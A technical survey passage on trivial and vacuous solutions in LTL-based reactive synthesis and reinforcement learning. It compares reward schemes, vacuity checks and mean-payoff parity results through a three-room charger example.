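Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumptions unchanged and restrict the strategy. It must satisfy the usual GR(1) condition and also be non-conflicting. This means that after every finite history the strategy allows, the environment can still satisfy all its recurring assumptions while the agent keeps following that strategy. An agent that stands in H forever fails the new requirement, because no behaviour of the door can make GF open true. The intended patrol meets it, because the environment can open the door each time the agent is in W or C.

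A designer cannot add non-conflictingness to the LTL formula, because the formula is true or false of a single run, while non-conflictingness depends on which other runs were possible. If the agent waits in W forever because the environment never opens the door, the run violates GF open, even though the agent has done nothing to prevent the door from opening.

The algorithm adds a fourth loop inside the other three. In the standard computation, a state where a is false joins a layer if the system can keep the play within that layer. The new computation also requires an available move by either player that leads closer to the goal. A corner where the robot can block the obstacle forever but has no route to its own goal therefore no longer counts as winning.

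This alone keeps it possible to meet the guarantees, but some runs might meet all of them while an assumption fails. The solver therefore checks each assumption in advance and, if a run could meet every guarantee while violating it, adds it to the guarantees. The addition doesn't change which runs satisfy the implication, since "if A then G" is equivalent to "if A then both A and G".

The number of set operations still grows as nmN² in the worst case, as with the standard algorithm. In practice the new algorithm was slower and produced much larger strategies. The table gives some of Majumdar and colleagues' results for mazes of different sizes.

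| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The size comparison is a little unfair to the new algorithm, because every strategy in the middle column wins by blocking the obstacle, and a robot that stays parked needs very little memory. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an obstacle that could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm's strategy then grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the new algorithm. Most of the new algorithm's extra states were therefore needed to do the task.

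Non-conflictingness only requires that the environment has some way to satisfy its assumptions, which the environment may be unable to use. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before it can continue to the upper right. Their robot leaves open the route to the upper right but not the way back, so it still blocks this obstacle. Non-conflictingness also doesn't limit delay, so in the door example an agent may stand in H for a million steps as long as it eventually moves away.

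The system can also become idle when the environment breaks an assumption by itself. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must serve every plane, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at the same time. If too many arrive, the implication is already true, and the system may stop serving planes. Non-conflictingness does not prevent this, because it only concerns the environment's recurring assumptions.

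### Vacuous satisfaction

Trivial solutions are an old problem in model checking, the task of checking whether an existing system satisfies a formula. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the example G(request → F acknowledge). A model in which no request ever occurs, perhaps because of a modelling error, satisfies this formula vacuously, so the result is no evidence that the system acknowledges requests.

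To detect this, a tool can replace one subformula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and check the system again. If the system also satisfies this stronger formula, the subformula did not affect the result.

The response formula G(w → F c) from the three rooms has two useful mutations. Replacing F c with "false" gives G ¬w, "never work". Replacing w with "true" gives GF c. An agent that starts at the charger and stays there satisfies both. An agent that starts at work and then parks at the charger satisfies only GF c, which is enough to make the original formula vacuous. Every patrol policy also satisfies GF c, so the vacuity check gives the same warning for a useful patrol as for a parked agent. The warning is correct, because the trigger w adds nothing to the formula in these rooms, but it doesn't show how much work the agent does.

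The vacuity check does not flag the parked agent for GF c. Replacing c with "false" produces GF false, which no run satisfies, so the agent satisfies GF c non-vacuously. Its behaviour depends on every part of the formula, but the formula requires very little.

Some errors in a formal requirement can be detected without a system to check it against. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a background in temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed goes above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, it stays above 100 for 20 seconds". This is always true. If the speed is 100 or less at any time in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that time, so the implication holds. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for the full 30 seconds,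 so the implication holds at the start.

Vacuity matters more in synthesis because the solver chooses the system. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) considers an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. It must never grant both clients access at once and must eventually grant every request. An arbiter that alternates between the clients forever satisfies this specification without reading the requests. If the first client's request is replaced with "true", the requirement for that client becomes GF g₁ ("grant client 1 infinitely often"), which the alternating arbiter also satisfies. An arbiter that grants access only on request does not satisfy it, because it grants nothing if no client makes a request.

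This difference suggests a way to exclude the alternating arbiter. Kress-Gazit and Torfah take their definition from work by Bloem, Chockler, Ebrahimi and Strichman on synthesizing non-vacuous systems. Under this definition, a system satisfies a specification non-vacuously if it satisfies no strengthening of that specification. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every system, because a system satisfies the full description of its own behavior, which is usually a strengthening. The condition is more practical with a fixed list of mutations, where the system must have at least one possible run that violates each mutation.

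However, this check is weak because a single run can satisfy it. For example, suppose an arbiter gives no grants until the first request arrives and then alternates between the clients forever. If no request ever arrives, it gives no grants, so it violates both GF g₁ and GF g₂. It therefore passes the check on both requests, even though it ignores every request after the first.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah also suggest strengthening the formula for each client to G(r ↔ F g), so that grants depend on requests. No system can satisfy this. Suppose a client makes no request at step 0 but makes one at step 1. The formula then forbids any grant from step 0 onwards, but also requires a grant at step 1 or later. They also describe a "skeleton" of the synthesized system, which marks each output as true, false or open. An output is open if the specification didn't determine it, so the designer can see which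 outputs the solver chose.

Heim and Dimitrova (2024), in *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, use "vacuous" in another sense, for a requirement that the rest of the specification already implies. In one of their examples, a program either adds 1 to x or sets it to 10,000 at every step, so also requiring x to be at least 10,000 infinitely often adds nothing. Their tool can detect this and solve a simpler game with only safety conditions. This speeds up synthesis but doesn't exclude any systems, including trivial ones.

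### Ranking correct systems by weights

All the remedies so far divide strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) argues that this is the wrong way to exclude trivial solutions. Extra Boolean requirements are easy to forget and hard to get right, and they often make a specification unrealizable, as G(r ↔ F g) does. They also restrict the system more than the designer intended. A designer usually wants an arbiter to give as few unnecessary grants as possible. To express this preference, the paper keeps the original formula and adds a numerical reward that ranks the systems satisfying it.

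The first example is an arbiter that serves one client and must grant every request in the same step or the next one. Three of the machines that satisfy this requirement are M1, which grants access at every step; M2, which grants each request immediately and otherwise does nothing; and M3, which delays a grant by one step whenever it can.

They then define two rewards. The first gives 1 for each step without a grant. The second gives 1 for each step without an unnecessary grant, meaning a grant made when no request is outstanding. A machine's value is its average reward per step on the worst possible input sequence.

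| Machine | Value when every grant costs | Value when only unnecessary grants cost |
|---|---|---|
| M1: always grants | 0 | 0 |
| M2: grants at once | 0 | 1 |
| M3: delays if possible | 1/2 | 1 |

If every grant carries a penalty, the worst input is a request at every step. M1 and M2 grant at every step and earn 0. M3 can answer two requests with one grant, so it grants every second step and earns 1/2. If only unnecessary grants carry a penalty, the worst input contains no requests. M1 still grants at every step and earns 0, while M2 and M3 give no grants and earn 1.

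The first reward selects M3, and the second rejects only M1. To choose between M2 and M3, the designer has to decide whether speed matters. Bloem and colleagues define another reward that is higher when grants come sooner. If a client makes a request every second step, immediate grants earn 1 and grants one step late earn 1/2. They combine several rewards in order of priority, so that a lower-priority reward only breaks ties in a higher-priority one. With speed first and unnecessary grants second, M2 ranks highest. They prefer this to a fixed deadline, because a suitable deadline depends on the number of clients and how long a step lasts.

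A solver can always construct an optimal machine if the formula contains only safety requirements. For the response requirement G(r → F g), which allows unlimited delay, an optimal finite machine may not exist. If the reward penalizes every grant, a machine that gives one grant every k steps earns 1 − 1/k. This reward rises with k, but no finite machine reaches the limit of 1. The requirement alone only allows delay, whereas adding this reward encourages it. Bloem and colleagues recommend penalizing only unnecessary grants. This removes the incentive to delay, but a machine that answers every request after a thousand steps still earns the full reward of 1.

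Adding the reward for speed makes such a machine score worse than M2. But this reward cannot exclude every delay, because the long-run average ignores any finite part of the run. For example, an arbiter could grant nothing for the first million steps, then give a single grant, which answers every request made so far, and behave like M2 from then on. It would satisfy G(r → F g) and have exactly the same value as M2.

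## Which satisfying policy reinforcement learning prefers

Bloem and colleagues chose to add a reward to their formula to rank the systems that satisfy it. A reinforcement learner always needs a reward, because it improves its policy by comparing numbers. When the only goal is GF c, someone has to design a reward to stand in for the formula, and that reward may unintentionally rank policies that satisfy it equally well. Some of these rewards are highest for an agent that sits at the charger. Others give every satisfying policy the same value, so details of the learning algorithm determine which one it learns.

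### Why the formula needs a substitute

A planner can run the end-component algorithm because it has the transition probabilities, which a learner lacks. The learner could estimate them first and then plan, but *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) objects that storing the estimates takes too much memory for all but small systems. The paper instead uses Q-learning, which needs no model. Q-learning keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state.

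GF c by itself gives Q-learning no reward to learn from, because no finite run settles whether the formula holds. The learning method LTL2Action, for example, rewrites the formula after each step into whatever remains to be done, and gives a reward when the formula becomes true. F c becomes true at the charger, but GF c is still GF c after each visit. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) leaves LTL2Action out of its tests on infinite tasks because the method never produces a positive reward for them.

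The usual substitute is a reward for visiting accepting states in the product of the MDP and the automaton. The first attempts, in 2014, used Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition also lists transitions that must eventually stop. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a learner using Rabin automata can miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. They switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses. Kazemi and colleagues instead translate the formula into an average reward. For GF c, an accepting visit is a step in C. The values below are for runs that start in C, with no reward for work.

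### Rewards that favour staying

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in C earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that repeats the loop C, H, W, H earns a reward only every fourth step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.91. Staying is the unique optimum because no policy can earn more than 1 per step and any trip out of C gives up at least one reward.

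A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. With γ = 0.999, the values are 1,000 and about 250, so their ratio grows from 3.4 to almost 4. As γ approaches 1, the ratio approaches 4, the length of the loop.

Plain discounting can even favour a policy that may violate the formula. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads, with probability α, to an accepting state where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. A has value 1/(1 − γ²) and B has value α/(1 − γ), so B's value is higher when α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). With α = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the values are 9.9 for B and about 5.3 for A, so the optimal policy chooses B for its more frequent accepting visits, despite a 1% risk of permanent failure.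 Hahn and colleagues had already found the same problem with average rewards.

Bozkurt and colleagues fix this with two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B, while every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1, so time spent away from the accepting states reduces the return very little. In their experiments, γ_B is 0.99 and γ is 0.99999.

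With those settings, staying in C has value 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. For the loop, the value v at each visit satisfies v = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99999³ × v, because three steps outside C separate one visit from the next, so v is about 0.997. For short loops, each step outside C lowers the value by roughly 0.001, the ratio of 1 − γ to 1 − γ_B.

The preference for staying is now small but still present. No policy can be worth more than 1 under this scheme, and one that keeps leaving C is always worth less than 1, so an exact learner would still settle at the charger. For a noisy learner, estimation errors may well hide a difference of 0.003. Long patrols lose much more. The patrol with k = 997 spends 999 steps outside C in each cycle and is worth only about 0.504, although it satisfies GF c with probability 1.

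In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, a robot in a nursery has to check on a baby repeatedly and return to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. The formula includes the useful work, since it requires the robot to go back to the baby after charging. Waiting at the charger forever would therefore violate it, and the learned policy moves between the baby and the charger.

### Rewards that leave the tie in place

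Hahn and colleagues' scheme removes the penalty for delay entirely. They add a sink to the product, a state that the agent can never leave. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent receives a reward only for reaching the sink, so the value of a policy is the probability that the agent eventually reaches it.

With ζ = 0.99, an agent that stays in C reaches the sink after about 100 steps on average, while an agent on the loop C, H, W, H takes about 400. Both reach it with probability 1, so both have value 1 without discounting. Hahn and colleagues intend this. They argue that a policy with a guaranteed accepting transition every ten steps is better than one with a 50% chance of accepting at every step and a 50% chance of never accepting. Under an average reward, the second policy would score higher, at 0.5 compared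 with 0.1.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue reach the same result by changing the discount. Their eventual discounting gives a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and applies γ only at those visits. The first visit adds 1 to the return, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps lie between them. Every run with infinitely many visits therefore has a return of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for staying in C, for repeating the loop, and for a run whose gaps between visits double forever.

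The table gives the values of five policies under all four schemes, with ζ = 0.99 for the sink. The last policy leaves C after the first step and never returns, so it violates GF c.

| Policy from C | Plain discounting (γ = 0.9) | Two discount factors | Rewarded sink | Eventual discounting (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in C | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Alternate between C and H | 5.26 | 0.999 | 1 | 10 |
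| Patrol with k = 1 | 2.91 | 0.997 | 1 | 10 |
| Patrol with k = 997 | 1.00 | 0.504 | 1 | 10 |
| Go to W and stay | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Plain discounting and the two discount factors give staying in C a higher value than the other policies that satisfy the formula. The sink and eventual discounting give every satisfying policy the same value. Plain discounting gives the patrol with k = 997 practically the same value as never charging again, because a reward 1,000 steps away adds almost nothing at γ = 0.9.

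### What breaks the remaining tie

Indifference causes a problem for a learner that picks the action with the highest value. Under the sink scheme, every move in the three rooms has value 1, including staying in W, because the agent can still go to the charger after waiting a step. If the agent always breaks the tie by staying, it never leaves W and its satisfaction probability is 0.

Hahn and colleagues noticed this and made their tool, Mungojerrie, choose uniformly at random among all the actions with the maximum value. In the three rooms, this again produces the coin-flipping policy, but nothing in the reward favours the amount of work that policy does.

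Eventual discounting has the same ties, and it also makes learning harder. Moves outside C have no reward and no discount, so Q-learning may never correct an estimate that is too high. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 values H and W at 20 and C at 19. The true value is 10 everywhere, yet these estimates pass every consistency check that Q-learning makes. Staying at W gives 20, moving from H to W gives 20, and C is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. An agent that follows these estimates leaves C for W and never comes back. Bozkurt and colleagues warn about this kind of false solution in undiscounted learning. If every discount factor is below 1, only the correct values pass the check.

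With that remedy, the learner again prefers to stay in C. Suppose it uses the sink with ζ = 0.99, discounts each step by a factor of 0.999, and receives a single reward of 1 on entering the sink. Staying in C is then worth about 0.91, and following the loop is worth about 0.72.

Short training runs can have a similar effect. In their version of eventual discounting for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase its return, Voloshin and colleagues add up rewards only to the end of a fixed-length run. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays in C makes 100 visits and an agent on the loop makes 25. Their returns are 10.0 and 9.3 with γ = 0.9, and 63 and 22 with γ = 0.99. According to the theory, γ should be close to 1, but in a fixed-length run, the return approaches a plain count of visits as γ approaches 1.

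The indifference therefore holds for exact values over infinite runs. Whether a learner settles into staying in one place depends on its discounting, run length and starting estimates, and on how it breaks ties.

### What the guarantees cover

Plain discounting does not guarantee that the learner maximises the satisfaction probability, as actions A and B show, but the other three schemes do.

- **Two discount factors.** As γ and γ_B approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability. There is a threshold for γ above which the optimal policy maximises that probability.
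- **Rewarded sink.** There is a threshold for ζ above which every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works.
- **Eventual discounting.** The optimal policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible one by at most 2m log(1/γ). To find m, take the expected number of accepting visits in the runs of a policy that violate the formula, and then the largest such number over all policies. With m = 10 and γ = 0.999, the shortfall is at most 0.02.

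All three guarantees concern the satisfaction probability, which is 1 for the parked agent and for every patrol, so staying at the charger meets each of them. With the two discount factors, the values of staying and patrolling both approach 1 in the limit, but an actual learner uses a fixed γ below 1, where staying always has the higher value.

A separate problem is that the thresholds depend on an environment the learner doesn't know. Take actions A and B again, with α = 0.99 and Bozkurt and colleagues' settings. B has a value of 0.99. If A's loop spends 10 steps between accepting visits, A has a value of 0.9902 and the learner chooses it. With 11 steps, A's value is 0.9892 and the learner chooses B, the risky action. A larger γ would correct this, but the designer would have to know the length of the loop to choose one.

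Hahn and colleagues observed a related effect in an experiment with two routes. The first route passes through many accepting transitions but ends where there are none. The second has no accepting transitions along the way but ends where they recur forever. In theory, the second is better for every ζ. But when ζ was close to 0, an agent on the first route was almost certain to fall into the sink along the way, and after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning still assigned both routes the same value. Mungojerrie then mixed the routes, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. At higher values of ζ, Q-learning distinguished the routes, and the probability jumped to 1.

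Eventual discounting needs m to be finite. This holds in a finite MDP, where only finitely many deterministic policies matter. In continuous environments, m may be infinite, because some policies make very many accepting visits before they fail. Voloshin and colleagues concede that nobody could distinguish such a policy from a correct one by watching it.

### Favouring speed on purpose

Some researchers see a preference for frequent visits as an advantage. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) decide against eventual discounting for their experiments because it gives the same value to every policy that eventually reaches a goal, however long the policy takes, and they consider efficiency important in practice. (Their formula for eventual discounting also discounts the first visit, which multiplies every value by γ and changes no ranking.) They use plain discounting of accepting visits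 instead, although they acknowledge that this may slightly lower the satisfaction probability.

DeepLTL is a multi-task agent, meaning it trains once and can then follow formulas it has never seen. In training, it receives random sequences of conditions to reach and to avoid. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a condition it should avoid, with discount factors between 0.94 and 0.998 depending on the environment. When given a formula, it extracts the sequences that would satisfy the formula and follows the one with the highest estimated value. For GF c, the sequence is to reach c again and again. A well-trained agent would stay at the charger, because that is the quickest way to complete the sequence.

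Discounted LTL, introduced by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman in 2014, builds the preference for speed into the logic. As Jackermeier and Abate describe it, a discounted "until" operator gives a run a value between 0 and 1, which is lower the longer the run takes to meet the requirement. For example, a discounted F c has value γᵗ if the first visit to the charger comes after t steps. Maximising this value is closely related to maximising discounted accepting visits, and Jackermeier and Abate state that the two problems coincide for simple formulas such as F c.

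For recurrence, the two can measure different things. Suppose F is discounted and G keeps its ordinary meaning, so a run is worth as much as its worst step. The value of GF c is then γ raised to the longest wait for the charger. With γ = 0.9, staying in C is worth 1. The loop C, H, W, H is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, because the agent waits three steps after it leaves the charger. The patrol with k = 997 is worth almost nothing. This version penalises long gaps, which ordinary LTL cannot do, but staying at the charger is still the best policy.

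Speed is probably a good tie-breaker for a surveillance robot, because visiting is its whole task. When the place a robot must visit is a charger, preferring frequent visits is counterproductive, because each visit takes time away from work.

### Scoring agents by accepting visits

The same preference appears in how researchers evaluate multi-task agents. Nobody can observe whether a run satisfies a recurrence requirement, so Jackermeier and Abate report the average number of visits to accepting states per episode. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) calls this measure standard for infinite tasks. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* counts completed accepting cycles over a fixed 1,000 steps.

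The counts over 1,000 steps in the three rooms depend heavily on the formula. For the response formula G(w → F c), the table uses the usual two-state automaton. This automaton accepts at every step where no request is unanswered.

| Policy from C | GF c | GF c ∧ GF w | G(w → F c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in C | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Alternate between C and H | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Patrol with k = 1 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
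| Patrol with k = 3 | 167 | 167 | 334 |
| Patrol with k = 997 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a single target, the count strongly favours staying put. Adding a second target removes that advantage, because an agent that stays at one target never completes a cycle. The count then favours the shortest loop, so an agent that does more work on each round still scores lower.

The recurrence tests in *DeepLTL* all involve at least two targets, such as GF blue ∧ GF green, where the colours are zones on a plane. An agent that parks in one zone therefore scores nothing. On that task, DeepLTL completed 4.16 cycles per episode, compared with 3.14 for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method. On a harder task with three zones to visit and one to avoid, DeepLTL completed 1.71 and GCRL-LTL 1.31. These results are good evidence that DeepLTL completes cycles faster, but much weaker evidence that it would continue indefinitely, since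 it completed fewer than two cycles per episode on the harder task. Voloshin and colleagues' experiments also use two targets: their simulated car has to visit two marked regions of a circular track infinitely often, whereas with only one region it could have parked there.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) reports how much staying in place can inflate the visit count. It also counts visits on persistence tasks, where the agent should reach a place and remain there. The average on those tasks is in the hundreds because every step in the right place counts as a visit. Visits on recurrence tasks are much sparser, but an agent that stayed at the only target of a GF formula would accumulate them in the same way. Scores on the two kinds of task are therefore not comparable, and an average over both would mostly reflect the persistence tasks.

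A raw count of visits also mixes speed with safety. An agent that completes ten cycles and then enters a forbidden zone has a higher count than one that completes five and stays out of the zone. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) counts visits only in runs without a violation and separately reports the proportion of runs that had a violation.

The choice of automaton affects the count too. In the three rooms, G(w → F c) and GF c are true of the same runs, but the patrol with k = 1 scores 500 under one automaton and 250 under the other. *PlatoLTL* reports that, for four of its formulas, the translation tool produced automata that register a visit on their first transition, whatever the agent does, which adds 1 to every score. The extra 1 hardly matters when the average is in the hundreds, but it would raise a score of 1.31, such as GCRL-LTL's on the three-zone task, by about 76%.

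This way of scoring is most likely to reward trivial policies in response tasks. An agent that never triggers a request leaves none unanswered, so it can collect an accepting visit at every step, as the first two rows of the table show. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* introduces a family of infinite-horizon response tasks and scores infinite tasks by accepting visits. If an agent can avoid the triggers in such a task, a high score may come from vacuous satisfaction. Counting the answered requests separately would show whether it does.

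## Adding an average task reward: visits become ever rarer

The rewards in the previous section are all proxies for the formula, and none of them rewards the agent for working. Suppose the designer now adds the task reward, which the agent earns for the work itself, and keeps GF c as a constraint. A policy is admissible if it satisfies GF c with probability 1, and the aim is to maximize the average reward over admissible policies.

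With an average task reward, the trivial policies are no longer optimal because they earn an average of 0. The patrol policy with k steps of work per cycle earns an average of k/(k + 3) per step. Each trip to the charger takes three steps, however long the agent has worked, so a larger k always earns more. No policy can earn more than 1 per step. To come within ε of that, a patrol needs k ≥ 3/ε − 3, which is 27 for ε = 0.1, 297 for ε = 0.01 and 2,997 for ε = 0.001.

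The shortest of these patrols charges every 3/ε steps. A designer might choose ε only as a numerical tolerance, but it would still limit how often a patrol can charge.

### Why no finite-memory policy is optimal

An average of 1 is attainable, but only with infinite memory. Suppose a deterministic policy has M memory values. Its next move depends only on the current room and memory value, so once the same room and memory value occur together again, the run repeats the same loop forever. The loop must contain C, or the run would violate GF c. If the loop contains no step in W, the average is 0. Otherwise the agent must cross H in both directions, so the loop has at least three steps outside W. It has at most M steps in W, because each of those steps has a different memory value. The average is therefore at most M/(M + 3), which the patrol with k = M attains for every M ≥ 2.

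Randomising doesn't let the agent reach 1 either. Under a randomised finite-memory policy, the pairs form a finite Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices left. With probability 1, the run ends up in a group of pairs that it keeps revisiting. Because the chain is finite, each pair in this group takes up a positive share of the steps in the long run. At least one of them has C as its room, so the long-run share of steps in W is below 1.

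Suppose the agent works for 1 step in the first cycle, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on, and visits the charger once per cycle. After n cycles, it has spent n(n + 1)/2 steps in W and 3n steps elsewhere, so its average so far is (n + 1)/(n + 7). In each later cycle, the average rises while the agent works and falls during the three steps away from W, but ends higher than it started. It therefore never drops below (n + 1)/(n + 7) again. Since this fraction approaches 1, the long-run average is exactly 1. The run also satisfies GF c, because every cycle includes a visit to C.

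| Cycles completed | Steps so far | Average reward so far | Latest gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.647 | 13 |
| 100 | 5,350 | 0.944 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 503,500 | 0.994 | 1,003 |
| 10,000 | 50,035,000 | 0.9994 | 10,003 |

The requirement does not lower the best long-run average reward, because GF c requires only that visits continue forever, while the average depends on how frequent they are. This growing patrol makes 1,410 visits in the first million steps and 586 in the second million. The total grows without bound, but the share of steps spent on trips to the charger falls to zero. The same must be true of every optimal policy, since the average can be 1 only if the share of steps not spent working falls to zero. The gaps between visits are therefore unbounded under every optimal policy.

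The average reward doesn't determine how quickly the gaps grow. An agent that doubles its working time after each visit makes only 20 visits in just over a million steps, and its average is also 1. An agent that sits at the charger for the first million steps and then starts the growing patrol is optimal too, because no finite part of the run affects the average. (A discounted reward would penalise the late start.) Admissible policies can therefore still tie, although all the tied policies now work almost all the time.

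The growing patrol's need for infinite memory hardly matters in practice. It uses one counter for the current cycle and another for the steps left in it, and two 32-bit counters would last for about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps. The growing gaps between visits are a more serious problem. A robot whose battery lasts 20 steps would run out of power in the 18th cycle, a little over 200 steps into the run.

### Games with an average reward and a recurrence requirement

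*Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2005) solves a more general version of the three-room problem, in which the player faces an opponent. The player receives the average reward if the run satisfies a parity condition, and −∞ otherwise. A parity condition assigns each state a numerical priority and requires the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. If the charger has priority 0 and every other state has priority 1, the condition is GF c.

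Their example of infinite memory has three states and no opponent. From v₀, the player can go to v₁ or v₂, and both lead back to v₀. The rewards are 10 in v₀ and v₁ but only 2 in v₂, which the player has to visit infinitely often. A memoryless deterministic strategy must choose v₂ every time and earns 6 on average. Choosing v₁ k times for each visit to v₂ earns 10 − 4/(k + 1), and a strategy that raises k by one after each visit earns 10. With M memory values, a deterministic strategy can earn at most 10 − 8/(3M), because its run ends in a loop of at most 3M steps that includes v₂. (The paper prints this bound with a plus sign, which is a slip.)

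*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) gives an even smaller example with two states. The player earns 1 per step by staying in one state but must keep visiting the other. A strategy that never stays for more than m steps in a row averages at most m/(m + 1) per step. Every finite-memory strategy that satisfies the condition has such a limit m, so none reaches an average of 1. For games without an opponent, Bouyer and colleagues construct an optimal strategy that works in rounds. In round i, the player visits the required state, then follows the best strategy for the reward alone for i steps. This is essentially the growing patrol from the three-room example.

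Bouyer and colleagues study these games to measure how much a requirement restricts a player. They let a strategy leave several moves open at each step, assign a penalty for every move it rules out, and use the average penalty as the measure. In the three rooms, a strategy could leave every move open for a long time, force one trip to the charger, and keep repeating this with ever longer open periods. Its average penalty is 0, so by this measure GF c doesn't restrict the agent at all.

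The player still has an optimal strategy when there is an opponent. In it, the player follows a good strategy for the reward for longer and longer periods, separated by short phases that secure the parity condition. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2005 that finite memory is always enough for the opponent, and Bouyer and colleagues later proved that the opponent needs no memory at all.

However, the requirement can reduce the average reward the agent can guarantee if an opponent decides when the agent may leave C. The agent has to visit C at some point to satisfy GF c, and the opponent can then keep it there forever. The run satisfies GF c but has an average reward of 0, whereas without the requirement the agent could stay in W and earn 1. If the agent can instead leave C with probability 0.1 at each step, a visit lasts ten steps on average. The growing patrol then still earns an average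 of 1, because the working periods eventually become far longer than the visits.

These games are also harder to solve than MDPs. Bouyer and colleagues show that deciding whether the player can secure a given average is in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is not NP-complete, but they do not have a polynomial-time algorithm. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the number of priorities, but a Büchi condition has only two. Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić (2018) later improved on the exponential dependence in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games*.

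### The corresponding results for MDPs

For MDPs, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments*, prove that the requirement is free within an end component that contains the target. Let v be the best average reward in the component without the requirement. Their policy earns v and satisfies the requirement with probability 1. In round i, it has two stages:

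1. Head for the target until the agent reaches it. Because moves are random, the number of steps this takes, kᵢ, varies from round to round.
2. Follow a reward-optimal policy for at least i·β·kᵢ steps, where β is the largest reward in absolute value, and for long enough that its expected average is within 1/i of v.

The trip to the target lowers the average reward over round i by at most 1/i, and stopping the reward-optimal policy after finitely many steps lowers it by at most another 1/i. The expected average in round i is therefore at least v − 2/i, which approaches v as i grows.

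To get within 2ε of v with finite memory, the agent can use rounds of fixed length instead. In each round, it heads for the target for n steps, where n is the number of states, and then follows the reward-optimal policy for a fixed number of steps, at least nβ/ε. It may miss the target in some rounds because its moves can fail, but its probability of reaching the target in each round is at least some fixed positive number, so with probability 1 it reaches the target in infinitely many rounds.

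For a whole MDP, the algorithm computes the best average in each suitable end component, then maximises the expected value of the component where the agent settles, all in polynomial time. The requirement can therefore affect where the agent settles, but not how it divides its time there. Suppose a one-way door leads from W to a mine that gives a reward of 2 per step and has no charger. Without GF c, the agent would go to the mine and average 2 per step. With GF c, it has to stay in the three rooms, where the best average is 1 and it still charges ever more rarely.

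Chatterjee and colleagues also show that if some deterministic finite-memory policy is optimal within an end component, then so is some memoryless deterministic one. When every move succeeds, this follows because a finite-memory policy ends in a loop, which can be split into loops that visit no state twice. None of these can have an average reward above the optimum, so if the whole loop attains the optimum, each of them does too. At least one passes through the target, and a memoryless policy can repeat it forever.

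In the three rooms, the only memoryless deterministic policies that satisfy GF c are staying in C and alternating between C and H. So whatever rewards the designer assigns to the rooms and moves, either one of these two trivial policies is optimal or no finite-memory policy is.

For example, suppose the designer adds a bonus b each time the agent enters C from H, to encourage charging. No value of b makes a regular patrol optimal. Alternating between C and H earns b/2 per step, while staying in W earns 1. If b is less than 2, the best average is still 1 and the visits become ever rarer, as before. If b is 2 or more, alternating is optimal, and the agent can stop working entirely.

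### Requiring the visits on every run

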